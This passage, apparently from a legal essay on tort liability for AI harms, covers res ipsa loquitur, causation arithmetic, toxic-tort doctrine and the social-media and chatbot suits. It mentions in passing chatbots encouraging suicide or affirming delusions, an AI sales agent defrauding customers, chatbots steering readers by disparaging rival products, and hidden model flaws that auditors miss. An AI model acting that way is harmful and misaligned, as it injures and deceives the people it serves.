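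The California Supreme Court went further in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). Joseph Ybarra had his appendix removed in 1939 and woke up with sharp pain near his right shoulder. He later developed paralysis, and the muscles around the shoulder wasted away. Two doctors who examined him thought the cause was a physical injury, not a disease. Because he had been unconscious, he could not say which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him, or with what. The defendants argued that he had to identify both the person and the instrument, since they could not all be to blame.

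The court instead required an explanation from everyone who had controlled Ybarra's body or the instruments that might have injured him. It reasoned that the doctrine is most useful when the defendants have access to the main evidence and the victim does not. The court limited its ruling to unusual injuries that patients suffer while unconscious during medical treatment. A chatbot user who cannot see the operator's instructions is in a somewhat similar position. But Ybarra knew he was hurt, and an appendix operation does not normally paralyze a healthy shoulder.

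### Control of the cause, or the kind of accident

*Res Ipsa Loquitur (Inference of Negligence in Civil Proceedings)*, from the New York State Courts' guide to the state's rules of evidence, lists the traditional test's three conditions. The event must be of a kind that ordinarily does not happen without negligence, something under the defendant's exclusive control must have caused it, and the claimant must not have contributed to it. Lawyers usually cite Section 328D of the Second Restatement (1965) for this approach, though that section requires only evidence that sufficiently eliminates other responsible causes.

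New York judges don't apply the control condition literally either. A claimant has to show that other explanations are unlikely enough to make the defendant's negligence the most probable one. Even so, a person hurt on a subway escalator lost because about 10,000 people a week used the station and any of them might have damaged the escalator. In 2013 a patient lost a claim against a doctor over a wire because several other people had taken part in the procedure. Ybarra might well have lost under that approach.

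The control test is hard to apply to AI because several parties affect what a model does. The developer trains it, the deployer adds instructions and connects it to other software, and users decide what to ask. Each can blame the others, much as the transit authority could blame passengers for the escalator.

Section 17 of the Third Restatement (2010) drops the control condition. A jury may infer negligence if such accidents usually result from carelessness by a certain group, such as surgeons or software developers, and the defendant belongs to that group. This test is easier to apply when several companies are behind a model. However, it requires some knowledge of how such accidents ordinarily happen, which may not exist yet for a new technology.

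### What a successful inference achieves

In most states the inference satisfies only the burden of production. The judge cannot then end the case for lack of evidence of breach, but the claimant still bears the burden of persuasion. The jury may reject the inference, and the defendant can offer evidence that casts doubt on it. According to the New York State Courts, a claimant wins without a jury's decision only in the rarest of these cases. The judges in *Byrne* favored the claimant more, since they expected the dealer to disprove negligence.

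Kahn and Lopatka (2020), in *Res Ipsa Loquitur*, question whether judges should give jurors a special instruction about the doctrine when judges already tell jurors that they may rely on circumstantial evidence. They wrote three invented cases: one clearly favored the claimant, one clearly favored the defendant, and one was close. All participants received the standard instructions, and some also received a res ipsa instruction. In two of the three cases, participants who received the extra instruction decided for the claimant more often, but the results were inconclusive. The main benefit of the doctrine is probably that it gets the case to a jury, which gives the defendant a reason to settle.

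The inference does not prove damage. It also does not prove that the event caused a particular injury, which is the main difficulty for the patients in the health-assistant example.

### The arithmetic of the inference

Twerski (2009), in *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur*, describes the doctrine as proof by generalization. The claimant relies on what is usually true of such accidents, and the defendant has to show that this one was different. Whether the generalization is sound depends on how many actors are careless, how often carelessness causes the accident, and how often the accident happens despite care.

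Suppose 5% of actors are careless and carelessness causes an accident 1 time in 100. Among a million actors, the 50,000 careless ones have 500 accidents. The chance that a given accident involved negligence depends on how many accidents the 950,000 careful actors have.

| How often careful actors have the accident | Accidents despite care | Accidents from carelessness | Chance of negligence, given an accident |
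|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 500 | 84% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 500 | 34% |
| 1 in 300 | 3,167 | 500 | 14% |

The same calculation can be written in terms of odds:

odds of negligence after the accident = odds before it × (accident rate with carelessness ÷ accident rate with care).

This gives odds of about 5.3 to 1 in the top row (5/95 × 100) and about 0.53 to 1 in the middle row (5/95 × 10).

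The middle row shows that an accident can be rare among careful actors without negligence being the more probable explanation. Careful actors avoid the accident 999 times out of 1,000, which may seem to mean that it does not ordinarily happen without negligence. But there are 19 careful actors for every careless one, so negligence is the more probable explanation only if carelessness makes the accident more than 19 times as likely.

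That is plausible for barrels, because people know how to stop them from falling out of windows. It is less plausible for AI models, which can misbehave even when the developer has been careful. The *AuditBench* experiments showed that even an auditor who knows a flaw exists often fails to find it. If a careless developer's model is only three times as likely to fail as a careful developer's, the bottom row applies and the chance of negligence is 14%. It would exceed 50% only if more than a quarter of developers were careless. That may be the case, given how fast they compete to release models, but nobody has good figures for the share of developers who are careless or for how much carelessness raises the chance of failure.

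A model that gives a dangerous answer once in ten million conversations may be about as safe as anyone knows how to make it, but it would still give 100 dangerous answers over a billion conversations. The failure rate is therefore better evidence of the developer's care than any one of those answers, and the developer usually has the data to calculate it.

### Letting a model's behavior count as evidence

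Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, applied the doctrine to machines. His main example is a collision in San Francisco in December 2017. A self-driving car run by Cruise, a General Motors company, began to change lanes at 12 miles per hour, then turned back when a minivan ahead slowed down. It clipped Oscar Nilsson, who had ridden his motorcycle into the space it had left. The police blamed Nilsson. He sued, and his complaint accused the car itself of driving negligently.

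Many scholars expected negligence law to fail in such cases because nobody could find the mistake among millions of lines of software. Casey argues that a jury can infer fault without finding the mistake, because the car's data logs record in detail how the car moved. This is convincing for traffic accidents, since jurors know how a careful driver changes lanes. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives the example of a general-purpose assistant that runs a smart home and malfunctions, burning the house down. Jurors have no such standard for judging that assistant.

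The inference could also help patients in hospitals. If a doctor follows advice she cannot check from a well-tested system, she may not have been careless, and the system's mistake may be impossible to explain. A court could then infer that the hospital that installed the system was negligent. But judges have considerable discretion over when to allow the inference, so patients could not count on it.

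Products liability law has a similar rule, the malfunction doctrine. If a product fails in a way that suggests a defect, the claimant can take the case to a jury without identifying the defect. In *Myrlak v. Port Auth. of NY and NJ* (1999), the New Jersey Supreme Court adopted such a test for manufacturing defects. It also held that res ipsa loquitur itself generally does not apply in strict products liability, where negligence is not at issue.

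Ramakrishnan would bring the malfunction doctrine into negligence law. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, that alone would satisfy the claimant's burden of production on breach. He suggests that courts could define a clear flaw either as behavior that would have been a serious crime or an intentional wrong if a person had done it, or as behavior that violated a clear safety expectation of users or other people. Encouraging a user to kill himself would qualify, as would telling a psychotic user he is right to think his mother is plotting to murder him. A stronger version of the proposal would also make the developer prove that it had been careful.

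He expects that people hurt in such cases could usually find evidence of carelessness eventually. But the search is expensive, which lowers the settlement they can hope for and may stop them from suing. Expert witnesses could also be scarce, because many independent specialists used to work for AI companies or depend on them for access to models.

One objection to inferring fault from the event is that claimants who must prove fault uncover internal documents that regulators and the public would otherwise never see. Ramakrishnan thinks it is unfair to make an injured person with a good case bear that burden for everyone else's benefit. He also notes that claimants already have reasons to look for such evidence. For example, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI rushed its chatbot to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers.

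The arithmetic above raises a more serious problem. Ramakrishnan argues that an egregious malfunction strongly suggests that the developer either skipped a precaution that would have revealed the risk or knew about the risk and released the model anyway. But perhaps no available test would have revealed it. That is hard to believe when a chatbot encourages suicide, since developers know about that danger and several have installed safeguards against it. It is more plausible when nobody has seen that kind of failure before. The inference should therefore be stronger for failures that are better known and easier to prevent.

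### How mock jurors divide the blame

A jury that hears such a case may not blame the company. In an experiment by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), 199 Americans acted as jurors in invented cases involving AI. Each judged two of four cases, which concerned a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. They first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot legally be at fault and had them divide the fault again among the other three.

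Of the 190 participants who passed the attention check in both cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI system at least once. When the AI was excluded, at least some of its share went to the victim or the user in 71 of these participants' 97 such judgments (73%). One participant initially assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI excluded, the same participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the deployer and 45% to the user. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court reduced her damages by her share of fault, the change would cost her $15,000.

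Some participants just scaled up the other three shares in proportion. In 26 of 95 judgments (27%), participants shifted more to the victim or user than proportional scaling would have. The 73% figure also includes two cases that the researchers wrote so that the deployer did not help cause the harm, so it was reasonable to blame someone else. But only about 25 of the 97 judgments came from those two cases, so at least 46 of the other 72 must have involved a shift.

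In the last round, some participants learned about legal rules under which a small change in fault percentages can greatly change the payment, such as a rule that gives nothing to a victim who is at least half at fault. A calculator showed them the resulting payments. Their judgments crossed the relevant threshold in only 10 of 258 cases, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that learned about more gradual rules. One participant who crossed it lowered the victim's share of fault from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before.

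Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and people who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. A victim could then collect all her damages from any one of them. That would help when jurors shift blame from the AI to a user who cannot pay, but not when they shift it to the victim. The experiment did not test whether jurors would infer negligence from a malfunction. Participants also decided alone instead of deliberating as real jurors do.

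### Strict liability instead of an inference

Strict liability would make proof of breach unnecessary. Justice Roger Traynor argued for it in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a California Supreme Court case about an exploding bottle. The majority relied on res ipsa loquitur, although the bottle had already left the bottler's hands. Traynor would have held the company liable without fault, arguing that an injured person can rarely find the cause of a defect, while a manufacturer can insure against the risk and spread the cost among its customers.

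Gabriel Weil and other scholars want strict liability for AI. One version, as Ramakrishnan describes it, would cover only harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts would accept this. They generally apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to the people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, and under the Third Restatement an activity in common use doesn't qualify. He also worries about lost benefits. A model that finds security holes can help many people who never pay the developer for it, but under strict liability the developer would have to pay for attacks made with it. He objects less to strict liability limited to clear malfunctions, but thinks an inference of negligence would have much the same effect.

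In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) disputes Traynor's point about insurance. Many victims already have health insurance. If the developer must also pay for their hospital stays, it buys liability insurance and raises its prices, so customers pay for two policies that cover the same bill. Strict liability could therefore leave the people it is meant to protect worse off, unless it makes products safer by enough to justify the extra cost. The argument is weaker when victims' own policies don't cover the loss, or when a health insurer can recover its money from the damages.

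Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), argue against a single rule for all AI. They think scholars have exaggerated the "black box" problem, because courts can often judge a company's conduct or a model's output without knowing how the model works. They would apply negligence, products liability, strict liability or new legislation, depending on the use and the type of harm. This makes sense for products as different as self-driving cars and chatbots. It is harder to apply to one general-purpose model that drafts contracts, gives medical advice and operates a computer, and the parties would have reason to argue over which category the harm belongs in.

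The European Union has chosen strict liability for defective AI products released from December 9, 2026. No American state has enacted such a rule for AI, according to Nguyen and colleagues. European claimants must still show a defect, damage and a causal link between them.

### Losses that are only financial

Even clear proof of carelessness may not help someone who has lost only money, because negligence law generally imposes no duty to protect others from purely financial loss unless there is a contract, invited reliance or some other special relationship. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court rejected a negligence claim against accountants by a lender who lost money relying on their carelessly prepared audit report. The rule does not affect financial losses that follow from bodily injury or property damage, so the hospitalized patients could still claim their bills.

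Ramakrishnan thinks this leaves a gap. Under existing negligence law, a developer who carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds customers on its own initiative would owe those customers nothing. Similarly, a stock trader whose escaped parrot repeats what sound like market tips would owe nothing to a stranger who invests on them. Courts also allow negligence claims for purely emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, so a child whom a chatbot drew into sexual conversations might not be able to bring one.

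His solution is to make developers take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs, such as fraud, if a person did them. He argues that developers owe this duty because they made the agent, have promised governments to guard against such behavior, and have users who depend on their care. He also points to *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank over an employee's fraud on an outsider, because the bank knew or should have known that the employee was a risk.

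He does not want a general duty to prevent financial loss, or even fraud by others. Such a duty could let people sue a programming teacher whenever a former student used skills learned in class to commit fraud online.

The narrower duty would still leave out most of the hidden financial harms described earlier. A programmer who loses time to an unhelpful tool has not suffered anything like fraud, and neither has a shopper who pays 80 cents more for eggs. The chatbots in the book experiment steered readers largely by making other books sound less appealing, which few courts would call fraud. A chatbot that lied about a rival product would come closer to fraud, but the customer would first have to discover the lie.

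### Harm without an accident

Res ipsa loquitur requires an event that someone can point to. A hospital stay in the health-assistant example does not qualify, because four out of five would have happened without the flaw. Suppose 5% of health assistants have such a flaw. The chance of a hospital stay is 5% with the flaw and 4% without it, so a stay is only 1.25 times as likely with the flaw. Learning that a patient went to the hospital would therefore raise the chance that her assistant was flawed from 5% to only 6.2%.

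The one-point increase across a million patients is much stronger evidence. If an equally large group of similar patients did not use the assistant, the difference between the groups would be about 34 standard errors, which is too large to be due to chance. A court might treat that pattern as the event from which to infer fault. But it would show only that the assistant was flawed, not that anyone had been careless, and nobody knows how often careful developers release assistants with flaws this large.

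The doctrine could become useful once someone examines the conversations. If the assistant told patients to take ten times the safe dose of a drug, a jury reading the logs could recognize a malfunction that no patient had noticed. But if the assistant was only a little slow to recommend seeing a doctor, each conversation would look normal.

Under strict liability, the patients would not have to prove breach. They would still first have to suspect the assistant, and they would still fail to prove causation because of the 20% figure.

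Liability can also discourage a company from looking for harm that it is best placed to find, since whatever it finds may help people sue. Ramakrishnan believes that negligence and strict liability both have this effect. He suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against developers that fail to investigate the harm they cause, but a developer would owe these only after somebody had sued and won.

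## Toxic torts: proving causation from population data

In the health-assistant example, even with proof that the flaw sent 10,000 people to the hospital, each patient has only a 20% chance of being one of them. Courts have dealt with this problem for decades in toxic torts, which are claims that a chemical, drug or other substance made someone ill. A tumor usually looks the same whatever caused it, so the best evidence of the cause often comes from epidemiology, the study of disease in populations.

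Judges therefore split factual cause into two parts. General causation means that an exposure can cause this kind of injury, and specific causation means that it caused this claimant's injury. *INFERENCE*, an article on methods for medical experts, phrases these as "can it?" and "did it?". In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), Judge Carolyn Kuhl explained that the two parts may need different experts. An expert on general causation need only show that a product can cause the harm in some part of the population. An expert on specific causation must know how much exposure the claimant had and what else could have made her ill.

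### From a study to a verdict

Edwin Hardeman's lawsuit against Monsanto, the maker of the weedkiller Roundup, went through every stage. Hardeman sprayed Roundup on his land in northern California for about 26 years, and in 2015 he learned he had non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer. That year the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, as probably carcinogenic.

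The studies had conflicting results. A Canadian study found that people who used glyphosate more than two days a year had about 2.1 times the usual odds of the disease. A Swedish study found about 2.4 times the usual odds among people who had used it for more than ten days in total. A much larger American study of more than 50,000 licensed pesticide users found no overall increase. The trial judge thought the case for general causation was weak, but in 2018 he ruled that three of the claimants' experts had used sound enough methods to testify before a jury.

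Hardeman's experts also considered other possible causes of his own illness, including a past hepatitis C infection, and pointed out that he had sprayed far more Roundup than the heavy users in the Canadian and Swedish studies. Monsanto answered that most cases of the disease have no known cause. In March 2019 the jury found that Roundup had been a substantial factor in his illness and awarded him about $80 million, which the judge cut to about $25 million. The Ninth Circuit upheld the result in 2021.

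### How judges screen experts

Many toxic-tort cases end before a jury hears them because the judge excludes the claimant's experts. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a case about the morning-sickness drug Bendectin, the U.S. Supreme Court told federal judges to check whether an expert's reasoning is reliable. They can consider whether anyone has tested the theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers and whether the field accepts it.

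Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires that the expert's knowledge help the jury, that the testimony rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the opinion reliably apply those methods to the case. Since December 2023 the rule has also explicitly required the side offering the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets these conditions. The committee that proposed the amendment thought too many judges had been leaving these questions to juries.

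Screening expert testimony matters most for general causation, because one ruling can end thousands of lawsuits. In litigation over heavy metals in baby food, a federal judge excluded some of the general-causation opinions of the parents' experts in March 2026, according to Law360's *Causation Experts Limited In MDL Alleging Toxins In Baby Food* (2026).

States have their own rules. Kuhl's ruling contrasts two California appeals. In *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), an expert concluded from a single clinical trial that a diabetes drug caused heart failure. The trial's researchers had warned that the finding might be a false positive, the expert admitted it could have been due to chance, and he had not considered other human studies that found no link. The appeals court upheld the exclusion of his testimony. In *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), a son blamed diesel exhaust at work for his father's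 fatal lymphoma. The trial judge excluded the son's three experts because no published study had concluded that diesel exhaust causes that disease. The appeals court reversed. It reasoned that the first victims of a new hazard should not lose because researchers have not finished studying it. It also held that judges should exclude bad reasoning without choosing between reasonable conclusions.

That approach would help the first people to sue over a new kind of AI harm. It also leaves jurors with the difficult job of deciding how much an incomplete body of research proves.

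### The attributable fraction and the doubling rule

Suppose *n* people have an exposure and a share *p*₁ of them fall ill, compared with a share *p*₀ of similar people without the exposure. The exposed group would have had *n* × *p*₀ cases anyway, so the exposure accounts for *n* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) of its *n* × *p*₁ cases. The relative risk, RR, is *p*₁ ÷ *p*₀. Dividing the extra cases by all the cases gives

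attributable fraction = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) ÷ *p*₁ = (RR − 1) ÷ RR.

If nothing else is known about the people who fell ill, the fraction of cases among exposed people that exceeds the number expected without the exposure can seem to be the probability that the exposure caused any one case. This fraction passes 50% when the relative risk passes 2, so some courts require a claimant who relies on population data to show that the exposure more than doubled the risk.

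*INFERENCE* puts lifelong smokers' risk of lung cancer at 25 times that of nonsmokers. The fraction is therefore 96%, so the rule poses no difficulty for them. For the painkiller Vioxx, the British study's two estimates of the increase in risk are 18% and 83%. These give fractions of 15% and 45%, so patients would lose on either estimate.

In the health-assistant example, the result depends on how bad the flaw is.

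| | Flaw raises admissions from 4% to 5% | Flaw raises admissions from 4% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Patients hospitalized | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Hospitalized because of the flaw | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Attributable fraction | 20% | 60% |
| Harm caused | $1 billion | $6 billion |
| Damages if everyone sues | Nothing | $10 billion |

With the larger flaw, all 100,000 patients can win, and the defendant pays for 40,000 people it did not harm.

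The rule also gives companies odd incentives near the threshold. A flaw that raises admissions to 7.9% does $3.9 billion in harm and costs the defendant nothing in damages, while one that raises them to 8.1% does $4.1 billion in harm and costs the defendant $8.1 billion. Damages therefore give a company at 7.9% no reason to spend money lowering the rate to 5%. Damages proportional to the probability of causation would remove the jump, but ordinary tort law does not award them.

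### Courts for and against the rule

The federal swine flu vaccination program of 1976 led to an early version of the rule. After being vaccinated, some people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a post on the lawyer Nathan Schachtman's blog, quotes the ruling in *Cook v. United States* (1982). The judge held that a relative risk above 2 among vaccinated people satisfied the claimant's burden of proof. He applied this to cases with the same delay between vaccination and illness, because the risk was concentrated in the first weeks.

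The main argument for the rule is that it follows from the standard of proof. Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014) quotes Judge Jack Weinstein, who wrote that an agency may ban a toxic substance even when the probability that it does harm is very low, but a court needs a probability above 50%.

When *Daubert* returned to the Ninth Circuit in 1995, the court considered the claims of two children with limb defects whose mothers had taken Bendectin. Most of the children's experts would say only that the drug could cause such defects, and no published study had found a statistically significant link. The judges held that the children had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk. They treated a smaller increase as evidence against causation, but accepted that a claimant might still win if other evidence set her apart from the average.

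The Texas Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997), when it overturned a jury verdict for a girl born without fingers on one hand. It required studies showing more than a doubled risk and a result unlikely to be due to chance. The girl's family also had to show that she resembled the people in the studies, and exclude other plausible causes with reasonable certainty. The court said a relative risk of 2 was not a "litmus test", because a badly designed study can also report a higher one.

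Other courts have refused to require a doubling of risk, especially for general causation. In 2002 the Ninth Circuit revived claims by people who lived near the Hanford nuclear weapons plant in Washington State. The trial judge had required a radiation dose large enough to double their risk, but everyone agreed that radiation can cause cancer, whereas general causation had been in dispute with Bendectin.

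In *Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products* (2011), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed testimony that benzene can cause a type of leukemia so rare that a study large enough to give a clear result was hardly feasible. The expert combined several kinds of evidence, including how benzene damages chromosomes, and the court held that the trial judge had been wrong to critique each piece separately. Brian Milward, a refrigeration technician, still lost his case, and in 2016 the same court upheld the exclusion of his expert on specific causation (whether benzene had caused his own leukemia). That expert had been unable to weigh the conflicting studies and had tried to rule out other causes of a disease that usually has no known cause.

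The diesel case probably could not have met the doubling rule. One expert estimated that the father's exposure would cause at most 3,875 extra cancers per million people, or about 0.4%. Roughly 2% of Americans develop non-Hodgkin lymphoma at some point, so even if every extra cancer were a lymphoma, the relative risk would be about 1.2 and the fraction of cases attributable to diesel would be about 16%. The expert nevertheless concluded that diesel exhaust was more likely than not a cause, and the appeals court decided only that a jury could hear him.

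### Why the fraction can be too low

The arithmetic behind the doubling rule implicitly assumes that the attributable fraction equals the probability of causation. In *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose* (1999), the epidemiologist Sander Greenland called equating the two without qualification one of the most common errors among expert witnesses. He and the statistician James Robins argued that the fraction counts only extra cases, and can miss people who would have fallen ill anyway but fell ill sooner because of the exposure. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* notes that courts treat hastening an injury as causing it.

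*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* demonstrates the problem with two exposed people and their unexposed but otherwise identical twins. In one pair the exposure brings death forward, and in the other nobody dies during the study. Suppose the study lasts 15 years, and in the first pair the exposed twin dies after 5 years and the unexposed twin after 10. By the end, one person in each group has died, so the relative risk is 1 and the fraction is zero. Counting deaths per person-year raises the fraction only to 20%, because the exposed group has one death in 20 person-years and the unexposed group has one in 25, a ratio of 1.25. The correct fraction is 100%, because the exposure caused the only death in the exposed group.

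The same could be true of the health assistant. If bad advice sent some patients to the hospital in March who would otherwise have gone in November, those patients are among the 40,000 whom the calculation treats as unharmed. The fraction would also be too low if the flaw kept some people out of the hospital. If it caused 12,000 admissions and prevented 2,000, the net increase would still be 10,000, but the flaw would have caused 24% of the admissions.

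Schachtman defends the rule on his blog, Tortini. The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a guide for federal judges, gives earlier onset as an example of when doubling is unreliable. Schachtman objects in *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) that researchers can calculate relative risk separately for different periods after exposure. In another post, he adds that the burden of proof remains on whoever claims that the average is misleading. Calculating risk by period would solve the problem in the twins example, since only exposed people die in the first five years. It works less well in a large, mixed population, because people whose illness the exposure has already brought forward are missing from later periods, and their absence hides others whose illness it brings forward into those periods.

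Even if the objection is right, a claimant with a low relative risk can still lose. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court case about smoking, treats the fraction as a lower bound on the probability of causation. A relative risk above 2 is therefore enough to show that causation is more likely than not, provided the study is sound and the claimant is typical. A relative risk below 2 leaves that question open, so the Ninth Circuit was wrong to treat a low figure as evidence against causation. But a claimant who can prove only that the probability is between 20% and 100% has not met her burden of persuasion.

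Even if she did, she might recover less, because a patient whose hospital stay came eight months early has a much smaller loss than one who would otherwise never have been hospitalized.

### Evidence about the individual

Most people who fall ill differ from the average, so details about them can raise or lower the probability that the exposure caused their illness. Doctors often testify that they considered every plausible cause and ruled out all but one. This testimony is convincing when the other causes are known and testable, but much less so when many cases have no known cause, as Milward's expert found.

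Suppose a patient using the health assistant is 30 and has no chronic illness, and people like her have a 0.5% chance of a hospital stay in a normal year. If the flaw adds one percentage point to everyone's risk, hers rises to 1.5%, which is a relative risk of 3, and the fraction of her risk attributable to the flaw is 67%. If the flaw instead raises everyone's risk by a quarter, hers rises only to 0.625% and the fraction stays at 20%. Being healthy helps her case only if the flaw adds to other risks more than it multiplies them, and she needs data on people like her to show that.

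*Individual causal attribution in occupational disease claims* proposes a more formal method. Experts would first check that an exposure can cause the disease, then estimate the size of the effect, and only then use statistical models to divide responsibility among a worker's job, habits and other risks. A result such as "30% work, 70% smoking" is useful to an insurance fund that can pay 30%, but of little use to an American jury applying the ordinary standard.

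### What carries over to AI

AI companies' records could make parts of this easier. Hardeman had to reconstruct decades of spraying, but a deployer's logs can record when each patient used the assistant, what she asked and what it told her. Researchers can then check whether people who relied on it more did worse, which is a standard sign of a causal link. Logs also help to find a group at higher risk. The reruns described earlier narrowed the claimants to the 100,000 patients whose advice the flaw changed, 14% of whom went to the hospital. Their relative risk was 3.5, which easily satisfies the doubling rule.

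However, a drug stays the same for years, while a developer may replace a model several times a year. Suppose a quarter of the patients used a version that raised admissions to 10%, and the rest used versions without the flaw. A study that treated the assistant as a single product would find a rate of 5.5% and a fraction of 27%, so every patient who sued would lose. If the researchers knew who used which version, they would find a fraction of 60% for the flawed one. By the time they publish, the company can truthfully say it has retired the model they studied.

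Every Bendectin tablet contained the same drug, but an AI assistant may give two patients different advice about chest pain because they described it differently or because it had stored information about them. An expert on general causation therefore needs to identify something that many users were exposed to, such as an instruction from the deployer or the assistant's tendency to agree with whatever the user says.

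A study also needs people without the exposure, who may be scarce, as METR's second trial suggested. People who don't use AI may differ from users in age, health or income. Comparing heavy with light users has the same weakness, since sicker people probably ask a health assistant more questions. Some members of the comparison group may also have used the flawed model without knowing it. If half of them used other apps built on the same model, and the flaw raised their admission rate to 10% too, the comparison group's rate would be 7% instead of 4%. The relative risk would fall from 2.5 to 1.43 and the fraction from 60% to 30%, so a plaintiff who would otherwise have won would lose.

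Hospitals that introduce an assistant at different times may offer the best comparison, because researchers can look at similar patients before and after each launch. But someone has to collect the data before every hospital has the assistant.

### The social-media trials

No court has yet worked through these problems for a general-purpose AI model. The lawsuits that accuse Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap of making their platforms addictive to children are the best guide so far, since they also concern software that shows every user something different.

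The companies asked Kuhl to exclude eleven general-causation experts from the coordinated cases in Los Angeles. Their main argument relied on Section 230, a federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what other people post. If a teenager becomes depressed after watching harmful videos posted by other users, the platform is not liable for the videos. The companies said the experts could not separate the effect of such videos from the effect of features like infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts.

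Kuhl rejected this in September 2025. She reasoned that an expert on general causation does not have to show that content is harmless, and that juries often separate one cause of distress from another, for example when someone loses a job during a divorce. She also thought that studies finding harm regardless of what users watched tended to implicate the features all platforms share. That inference is questionable, because a study that doesn't record what teenagers watched can't rule out that harmful videos caused most of the effect. Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* reported that she allowed ten of the eleven experts to testify.

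K.G.M., a young woman who said that compulsive social media use had contributed to her anxiety and depression, brought the first individual case to reach a jury. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025), Judge Kuhl refused to end the case before trial. K.G.M. had testified that infinite scroll harmed her and that YouTube's autoplay contributed to her addiction, and a psychiatrist, Kara Bagot, was prepared to testify that such features can cause that kind of harm. The ruling did not require a relative risk figure. It applied California's "substantial factor" test and left specific causation to the jury.

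This is far more generous than *Havner*, partly because of the type of injury. California juries can award damages for emotional distress without hearing an expert, but a federal court handling claims that the cholesterol drug Lipitor caused diabetes excluded the experts and did not let patients testify to causation, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Social Media Judge Eyes Users' Authority to Testify on Distress*. People can tell whether they felt unable to put down a phone, but not what caused their diabetes. The health-assistant patients, like most victims of hidden harm, are in the same position as the Lipitor patients.

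K.G.M.'s own account may not be fully reliable either, since a depressed teenager might use social media more because she is depressed. For later trials, Kuhl allowed the companies to present evidence of other causes, including sexual assault (Daily Journal, *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial*, 2026). She also admitted newly produced records of a user's account, but barred Snap from relying on part of an expert analysis that came too late for the claimant to answer (Daily Journal, *Judge narrows expert testimony ahead of second social media bellwether trial*). Account records can help either side, since they might show that a girl scrolled until 3 a.m. every night or that she hardly used the app in the months when she became ill.

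In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube liable for $6 million in damages. Judge Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies have appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

Later cases ended without verdicts. A Florida teenager dropped his claim against Meta days before trial in July, after the other companies had settled with him (Constantin, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*, 2026). A trial of claims by two more teenagers was due to start on October 28. TikTok and YouTube had already settled with both teenagers, and Meta with one (Novak Jones, *Meta and Snap Face Major Legal Test of Youth Social Media Addiction*, 2026). Meta settled with the other that week (Claims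 Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). On November 2, during jury selection, Snap announced settlements with both, which ended the trial (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

Thousands of claims remain. One verdict under appeal is little evidence of how often claimants can prove specific causation, and companies settle for many reasons, including to keep executives off the witness stand. The largest payment came from a different kind of case, in which Meta agreed in August to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

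School districts are suing in federal court, where Rule 702 applies. They say they spent money on students whose mental health the platforms had damaged, so they too rely on harm across a group. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers admitted much of their experts' testimony. In March 2026 she also barred the companies' experts from telling the jury that social media isn't harmful to children (Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026)). Hollingsworth LLP's *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026) criticizes her for leaving to the jury the kind of reliability questions that the 2023 amendment gave to judges. The firm writes for defense lawyers, but a stricter judge could have excluded the same research. Snap, YouTube and TikTok settled the first district's case in May, according to a source cited in Syracuse Law Review's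 *Legal Challenges Continue Against Social Media Companies*.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

Families who sue over chatbots face less difficulty with Section 230, because they can argue that the company's own model generated the harmful messages, but specific causation is harder. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother blamed a companion chatbot for the suicide of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge let the main claims proceed in May 2025, but the parties settled before any ruling on the merits. *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, a February 2026 review by the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports that no court had decided duty, defect or causation in the Raine family's case against OpenAI. It adds that California's courts were considering whether to coordinate several suits against OpenAI, as they had done with the social-media cases.

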